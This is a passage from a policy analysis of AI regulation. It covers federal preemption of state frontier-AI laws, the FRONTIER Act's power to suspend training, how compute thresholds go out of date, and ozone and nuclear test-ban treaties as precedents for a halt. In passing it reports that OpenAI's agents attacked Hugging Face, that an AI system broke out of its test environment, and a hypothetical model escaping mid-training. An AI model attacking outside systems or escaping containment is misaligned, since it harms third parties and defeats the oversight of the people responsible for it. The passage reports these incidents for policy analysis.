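| November 2025 | Preemption in the annual defence bill | Failed |
| December 11, 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | One lawsuit joined, against Colorado's old law |
| March 20, 2026 | White House framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Not enacted |
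| June 4, 2026 | Draft bill with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development | Sponsors split it into several bills |
| July 1, 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement on preemption | Still a proposal |
| July 23, 2026 | FRONTIER Act | In committee, with one sponsor rewriting it |

Trump had called for the November 2025 attempt, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). After it failed, he issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. The Commerce Department was supposed to publish a list of those laws by March 11, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Even after the Justice Department joined xAI's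 lawsuit against Colorado's law, it was unclear which law would be challenged next, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

The Federal Trade Commission proposed that federal law overrides a state law such as Colorado's to the extent that they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. Even if EPIC is wrong, a frontier AI law would be difficult to override this way, because it's hard to see what federal rule a company would break by publishing its safety framework.

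The June draft, the Great American AI Act, was the most serious threat to state frontier laws because it had sponsors from both parties and offered federal safety requirements in return. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) wrote it. The bill would have barred states from regulating how companies build AI for three years, while still letting them regulate how people use it. Large developers would have had to publish safety plans and undergo an independent audit every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

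That division would have hindered a halt, because a state licence for training is a rule about how companies build AI, and no state could have introduced one until the freeze ended. In three years, a developer with 100,000 H100s can complete about 37 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. At a Washington panel on December 1, Fiefia said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

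Accounts differ on whether the draft would have overridden the existing frontier laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* says it wouldn't have. But Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Trahan's office said the California, New York and Illinois laws would be "federalized", and her office is the better authority on her own bill.

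The draft divided people who wanted stronger regulation. The lawyer Charlie Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that the draft as written would do more harm than good (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

### The FRONTIER Act

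The sponsors moved the safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), the Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin cited an AI system that had broken out of its test environment that week. But the June draft already contained much of the bill, so the attack can't have been the bill's main cause.

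The bill's most important provision for a halt is a power to stop training. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewing it would require a new finding. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

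Suppose the Californian company's training was due to run from March 1 to July 24, 2027. If a partly trained version escaped on April 1, the Secretary might issue a provisional order the next day and a final order when the provisional one expired on May 17. Together, the orders could pause training until August 15, and the run would then finish in early December. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

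This is a stronger stop power than anything in the state laws or the EU's AI Act, but it isn't a licence, because the run would go ahead unless there was evidence of imminent danger. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from improvised orders like the letter to Anthropic, but it could rule out some of the older presidential powers that supporters of a halt might want to use.

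The summary lists stolen weights and loss of control among the incidents that companies must report, without mentioning that anyone must have been hurt, so the definition looks broader than the state one. But officials could only raise the compute threshold, whereas MIRI expects it will need to be lowered. The public registry would also list only companies, not their training runs.

Section 9 of the July version would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The sponsors wrote that they were aiming at SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws are safe. The bill would preserve laws that apply to everyone, so California could probably continue its lawsuit against OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance.

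A supporter of a halt could reasonably have accepted this bargain, since the state laws can't stop a run and the federal one sometimes could. But Congress might have weakened the stop power and kept the preemption, and states would then have lost their laws in exchange for very little.

### The November rewrite

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau and colleagues report majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, and say that Democrats also gained full control of six more states. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice.

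Sixteen days later, Trahan released an outline that replaced the bar on state laws with "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. The outline would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to Politico, which Lau and colleagues summarise. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

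A federal minimum standard would still leave disputes about which state laws are more protective. Suppose federal law required a report within ten days of any escape, while New York required one within 72 hours but only after an injury or certain kinds of deception. New York's deadline would be stricter, but its rule would cover fewer escapes. A court could keep the state law, strike it down or try to combine the two.

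The election makes broad preemption much less likely for the next two years, since a Democratic House would have to vote for it. But it doesn't guarantee a federal safety law, because Trump can veto bills until January 2029 and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majority needed in each house to override him. The current bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Nobody on the December 1 panel was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

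### One rulebook or fifty

The main argument for preemption is cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, an effect that depends on CCIA's own assumptions. Very few of the 131 state AI laws that CCIA counted as enacted in 2025 concern frontier models, so its estimate is of little use in judging what SB 53 costs.

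CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, has a better point about consistency. He told the December panel that states might define the same AI products differently, and that conflicting rules hurt smaller businesses most and may lead them to leave some states. This is a serious concern for most AI laws, but less so for the frontier laws, because their main duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue, and the three states copied much of their text from one another. Companies must track two reporting deadlines, which seems manageable.

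Opponents of preemption answer that states acted because Congress didn't. Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy" and argued that federal lawmakers can copy their experiments, although he would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, accepts that a federal law could bring consistency, but wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, complained that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

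### No ruling on a frontier law

No court is known to have ruled on whether the California, New York or Illinois law is valid. The nearest recent case concerns Minnesota's ban on AI that undresses people in photographs. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect. In September a federal judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm. The judge didn't need to decide whether xAI was likely to win. xAI has appealed.

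The ruling is somewhat reassuring for other states, though it doesn't settle whether such a ban violates free speech. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026. If a developer waited until late December to ask a court to block it from taking effect on January 1, the developer would have to explain an even longer delay.

### Why some rules lasted

| Rule | In effect when the pressure came? | What it asked of companies | Outcome |
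|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | Yes | Reports on large runs and clusters | Revoked |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Mostly not | Licences for chip exports to most countries | Withdrawn |
| SB 1047 | No | Safety protocol and shutdown ability before training | Vetoed |
| RAISE as passed in 2025 | No | No deployment at an unreasonable risk | Replaced with disclosure duties |
| Utah HB 286 | No | Safety plans and incident reports | Died in the state senate |
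| Colorado's 2024 Act | No | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Replaced with notice duties |
| EU high-risk duties | No | Testing, documentation and human oversight | Delayed by 12 to 16 months |
| EU systemic-risk duties | Partly | Notification, testing and risk reduction | Unchanged |
| SB 53 | Mostly | Published framework and incident reports | Unchanged |
| Chip controls on China | Yes | Export licences | Loosened for some chips, tightened for rentals |

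Whether a rule is a statute or an executive action mostly affects how quickly it can be removed. Trump ended the 2023 executive order in a day, while his allies in Congress have tried for a year and a half to override state statutes without success. But the chip controls are executive rules and have lasted four years, and Colorado's Act was a statute that didn't survive long enough to take effect.

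Laws that take effect soon after they are signed seem more likely to survive. Once companies have paid to comply with a rule, they save less by getting rid of it, and legislators can no longer present a delay as extra time to prepare. SB 53 took effect about three months after Newsom signed it, whereas Colorado gave opponents of its law two years. Timing may explain only part of this pattern, though, because legislators often give companies more time when a law is demanding. Such a law could fail because of its demands rather than the long wait.

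Industry support explains more of the cases. SB 53 largely made compulsory what the leading developers said they already did, and in August OpenAI asked California to strengthen it. The rules that companies fought hardest, including SB 1047 and the Diffusion Rule, are gone. But there are two important exceptions. The EU kept its systemic-risk duties although chief executives had asked for a delay, and the United States still requires licences for chips that Nvidia would like to sell. In both cases, officials had their own reason to keep the rules. Opponents outside industry can also defeat a law, as the White House did in Utah.

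Public incidents have prompted new proposals more than they have protected existing laws. According to Bullock, the Trump administration's attitude shifted because of the hacking abilities that Anthropic announced with Mythos in April 2026. The attack on Hugging Face added to the pressure on Congress that summer, but the Senate had rejected the moratorium a year earlier. The November rewrite followed both the incidents and an election, and it's impossible to say which mattered more.

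Ten cases are too few to separate these explanations, and they aren't independent. The same administration was behind much of the pressure in the United States, and the RAISE Act became a near-copy of SB 53. SB 53 has also been in force for only eleven months. None of the ten required a domestic developer to get permission before training. The closest precedents, SB 1047 and the Diffusion Rule, both failed, which is discouraging for supporters of a halt. But the chip controls on China show that a licensing requirement can outlast a change of president when leaders of both parties want it.

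## Do partial laws bring a halt closer or delay it?

Partial laws probably bring a halt a little closer if they train officials, track chips or expose failures. They can delay one if they remove the harms people notice without restricting AI training. No country has moved from a partial AI law to a halt, so the only evidence is arguments among campaigners and researchers, plus the record of older treaties that began with a partial step.

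### What a later law could reuse

MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* separates laws that are easier to pass from laws that would address the main danger. It describes the easier ones as "functioning more as stepping stones to more ambitious legislation". But MIRI says it has much more to offer on the harder laws, and the paper doesn't explain how the easier ones would lead to them.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI, sets out what governments would have to do now to keep the option of restraining AI later. The measures include mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware; protection for whistleblowers; and chips that must confirm their location to work. Barnett calls them initial infrastructure and says they don't amount to a halt.

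An early start matters most where governments can't easily make up for lost time. Barnett rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse and progress in algorithms as almost impossible. A government that starts a chip register in 2030 will struggle to find chips that changed hands several times in 2027, but it can order companies to publish safety frameworks at any time. By this standard, a chip register would be the most useful partial law, but nobody has yet enacted one for domestic data centres.

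The state frontier laws do less to bring a halt closer. Barnett concedes that close monitoring of training may have little direct use in a system based on liability or on companies' reports about their own safety frameworks. California's system is much like this, so its officials have little reason to build the monitoring a halt would need.

Staff and definitions are easier to reuse. If Congress created a training licence in 2029, the new authority could draw on New York's list of developers, Illinois's auditors and BIS's licensing officers. The EU could not fine a model developer until about two years after it adopted the AI Act. If reusing existing resources saved the new authority one year, a developer with 100,000 H100s would have time for about twelve fewer unlicensed training runs of 10^26 FLOP.

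Governments could also connect laws that now operate separately. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests supplying the newest AI chips only to those who take part in a shared system of frontier regulation. BIS already attaches conditions to chip exports, so it has some experience with this kind of rule.

### Reassurance and political effort

A weak law might instead satisfy people who would otherwise have demanded a strong one. In the essay *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, a supporter of a ban hopes that modest rules will make politicians readier for strict ones, but worries that politicians will respond that they already have rules. The writer found the research inconclusive. The best study was a 1983 review of the "foot-in-the-door" effect, the idea that someone who grants a small request will more readily grant a large one. Its results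 were mixed, and some showed the opposite effect. Those experiments mostly involved individuals doing favours, so they are weak evidence about legislatures.

The short record of AI laws also supports both answers, since Illinois added an audit to California's model while New York gave up its ban to match California's law. But without a California law to copy, Hochul might have vetoed New York's bill.

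Newsom warned of false reassurance when he vetoed SB 1047. There is little sign of it so far. AI was still a major issue for many voters in November 2026, ten months after SB 53 took effect, though that may only be because most of them had never heard of the law.

Campaigners also have limited time and money. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI complains that indirect projects have drawn funding, talent and attention away from telling politicians plainly about extinction. He reports that ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year, and that 112 backed its campaign for binding regulation. His main targets are technical safety work and cautious think tanks, but his complaint would also apply to a group that spent a year on a transparency bill.

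A reader replied that only about 35 of the 112 signatories were among the 650 members of the House of Commons, and that signing a statement carries little risk for a politician. Alfour pointed to two debates in the House of Lords as further progress. The campaign shows that politicians will listen to the direct argument, which Alfour says many advisers had doubted, but not that they would vote for a ban.

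Supporting a modest bill need not take much away from work on stronger ones either. The essay on weak regulations points out that a group can endorse SB 53 or RAISE in a short statement. It also says neither bill was competing with a stronger one, which isn't quite true of RAISE, whose final text replaced a stronger version. Still, the Future of Life Institute's *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation* (2025) called new legislation a landmark and said in the same sentence that more work remained.

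A LawAI commentator asked people who rejected SB 1047 and RAISE in the hope of a better federal law to describe that law and give a reason to expect it from Congress. It is fair to ask the same of people who support a ban. They can describe their law in detail, but they would have more trouble giving a reason to expect it from Congress, since Trump can veto bills until January 2029.

Another objection to indirect measures is that policies that don't target superintelligence directly will predictably fail, as ControlAI's leaders, Leahy and Alfour, argue in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*. If America banned new data centres, they say, companies would work on better algorithms, make more use of the data centres they have, or build abroad. They cite a claim that OpenAI may have spent about $43,000 training GPT-2, an early language model, and that training an equivalent now costs about $73,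 nearly 600 times less.

This argument is weaker against disclosure laws, which aren't presented as slowing anyone down. Leahy and Alfour also want international agreements to regulate and monitor what they call "precursors", including computing power. Officials would need registers to do that. Leahy and Alfour differ from people who support partial laws as stepping stones mainly over what to ask politicians for first.

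### A defence for developers

A developer that follows a weak law can use its compliance as a defence. After an accident, it could show a court its published framework, audit report and receipt from New York. American courts usually treat obeying a safety statute as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still find that a careful company would have done more.

The defence is much stronger if legislators write it into the law. Early drafts of California's SB 813 would have done so, but the summary of the final law does not mention that provision. Supporters of a halt probably have more reason to watch for such clauses than to oppose disclosure.

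Compliance may help a company more in politics than in court, since an executive can tell a legislative committee that the company already obeys every frontier AI law in the country. But published promises can also hurt a company that breaks them, because prosecutors and journalists can quote them.

### How fast a threshold goes out of date

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table applies both rates to a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, the threshold in the state laws. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unmonitored, can do about 2 × 10^23 useful operations in a year.

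| Yearly fall in compute needed | An equally capable model takes only 10^25 FLOP after | Sixteen H100s can train one within a year after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 18 months |

Few people expect the higher rate to last for years. Even at the lower rate, a developer could train an equally capable model below the EU's threshold by early 2029.

The largest models will exceed the thresholds for as long as developers keep enlarging their training runs, but smaller models that are nearly as capable can fall below them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, which could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding in 2024 but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. A few months later o3-mini, another small model, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

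These models do better when they run longer on a question, which takes more inference compute, the computing a finished model uses to produce answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing threshold regime attaches its duties to training compute and none to inference compute. A developer can therefore make a model more capable after training without getting closer to a legal threshold.

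*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites methods that improve a finished model as much as increasing its training compute 5- to 30-fold would. It suggests setting thresholds lower to leave a safety margin. A 30-fold margin would lower the state threshold from 10^26 to about 3 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold and not far above the level at which MIRI would ban training.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Defenders answer that a threshold only has to select the models that deserve a closer look. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls useful thresholds pragmatic compromises between what regulators care about and what they can measure. Such a compromise works reasonably well if somebody can revise it quickly. The European Commission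 can do that, but the thresholds in the state laws are written into the statutes.

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer regulating companies to regulating models, with a trigger such as yearly spending on AI research or on compute. This would cover a start-up with billions from investors and no revenue, which the state laws mostly don't cover, and it would keep working when algorithms improve. The trigger identifies which companies officials should watch, but a halt also needs a rule about which training runs to forbid.

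Better algorithms are at least as much of a problem for a halt as for a partial law. Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on training compute wouldn't pause AI, even if it were set below the compute used in current runs, because data and algorithms would keep improving. That is why MIRI's draft treaty also restricts some research. Since a ban would have the same flaw, outdated thresholds are a weak reason to prefer one to partial laws, though they are a good reason to let officials lower the thresholds.

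### Where opponents of a halt would stop

Some people who don't want a halt think disclosure is enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan provide some of the best support for this view, although they don't commit to any particular set of duties. They argue that experts disagree about which risks are serious and how to measure them, so regulation should mainly reduce that uncertainty, at least for now. On this view, it would be wasteful to give up useful AI before anyone knows whether the danger is real.

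Barnett replies that there may be no clear signal before it is too late. Ball and Ramakrishnan partly support this, saying that dangerous properties will probably arise during training, when they are hardest to assess. A law that relies on reports at release would miss that stage. A law that required developers to run tests during training and send the results to officials would suit both sides better.

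Others doubt that even disclosure laws can keep up. Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, wrote that laws like California's SB 813 become outdated almost immediately. This criticism is fair for detailed technical rules, but less so for duties to report accidents or protect whistleblowers, which depend little on how developers build models.

A more suspicious opponent might support disclosure in principle but fear that a register will lead to control, because governments that list dangerous things usually end up wanting to act on them. Barnett gives this fear some support, writing that governments need largely the same infrastructure to steer or slow AI as to halt it. The opponent might also worry about how long controls would last, since none of the treaties Finke surveyed, including the main nuclear and ozone agreements, sets out conditions for ending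 the whole treaty.

Supporters of registers can reply that a government can interfere without one. Commerce had no register when it sent its letter to Anthropic in June 2026, and better information might have allowed a narrower order. Legislators could also limit what officials do with a register. In 1986 Congress barred the federal government from creating a registry of firearms, largely because gun owners feared it would lead to confiscation. A similar clause in an AI law would reassure opponents, but it would make the register much less useful to supporters of a halt.

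### From Vienna to Montreal

The ozone treaties are probably the best example of a weak first step that led to a strong one. By the early 1980s, many scientists believed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals found in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Countries couldn't agree on specific controls, according to the Government of Canada's *Protecting the ozone layer*, so the Vienna Convention of 1985 provided for monitoring and research but no binding cuts.

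The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987, with binding limits. According to the EPA, the US environmental regulator, a 1990 amendment required developed countries to phase out CFCs by 2000 and developing countries by 2010. A 1992 amendment made the schedule much faster. The EPA expects the ozone layer to recover fully around mid-century.

The Vienna Convention helped, mostly by giving governments a place to negotiate. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* credits it with the legal framework and the secretariat that the protocol used. Its legal force can't have mattered much, because the convention entered into force in September 1988, a year after countries adopted the protocol, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1990).

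Events outside the treaty did more. In May 1985, two months after the convention opened for signature, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. American chemical companies came to support an international limit, partly because they feared that the United States would otherwise regulate only them, and the largest could expect to sell the replacements. LegaCarta's *Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* says the treaties also require states to close their borders to suspect substances and to devices containing them. Once a chemical was on the protocol's list, a two-thirds majority could speed up the cuts without every country ratifying the change.

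The same design has done less for the climate. The UN's 1992 climate convention also left binding cuts to later agreements, and global emissions have risen since. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) relays advice from Maas and Villalobos that an AI convention should list its planned protocols at the start, with timelines for negotiating them. Such a list would make delay more embarrassing for governments, but they would still have to agree on the limits.

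### The partial test ban

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left underground tests legal, mainly because they couldn't agree on the inspections needed to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The treaty's preamble said they wanted to end all tests permanently. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

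Much of the public's anger had been about radioactive fallout, which scientists were finding in milk and in children's teeth. When the partial ban moved tests underground, most of the fallout stopped and the protests faded. The ban also strengthened underground testing, because President Kennedy promised to keep up a vigorous underground programme to win over American military leaders.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty was also hard to tighten. In 1991 its members considered turning it into a complete ban, but each of the three original powers had a veto, and the United States and Britain opposed the change. A separate comprehensive treaty opened for signature in 1996. It can't enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and several of them, including the United States and China, still haven't.

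A supporter of the 1963 treaty could fairly say that no complete ban was on offer, so without the treaty there would probably have been more fallout. The comprehensive treaty has also helped create a strong norm against testing, even though it is not in force. Between 1999 and 2025, only North Korea is known to have tested a nuclear weapon.

### What AI laws have in common with each

The Vienna Convention did not restrict CFCs, so the problem stayed visible and got worse until governments acted. Disclosure laws similarly keep a problem visible if they make failures public. California's incident reports are confidential, so they do less to make failures public than OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, which helped prompt hearings and bills.

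Controls on release are closer to the partial test ban. If officials blocked the release of every dangerous model but let companies train and use such models in-house, the public would see fewer accidents while the most worrying work continued. China's filing system already comes close to this. Campaigners for a halt should probably worry more about a successful release law than a weak disclosure law.

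The interests involved in AI look more like those in the 1963 test ban than those in the CFC phase-out. Chemical companies could replace CFCs and keep their customers. AI companies could sell narrower tools, as Aguirre proposes, but several have told investors that they are building superintelligence, and their governments want the military and economic lead it might bring.

Neither history fits AI closely. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects objections to the nuclear comparison, including the speed of AI development and the lack of any agreement on its risks like the one that followed Hiroshima. In the ozone case, scientists could measure the ozone over Antarctica, but nobody has an instrument that shows how close a model is to escaping human control. A kilogram of CFCs also did no more damage in 1987 than in 1985, whereas the compute needed for a given AI ability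 would fall about 16-fold over a period as long as the two and a half years between Vienna and Montreal, at the lower of Barnett's rates.

CFC damage also built up slowly, and the ozone layer could recover once countries tightened the rules. A government that tightens its AI rules too late may not be able to reverse the damage, because a developer can copy a finished model in minutes and, as Barnett points out, nobody can yet prove that every copy is gone.
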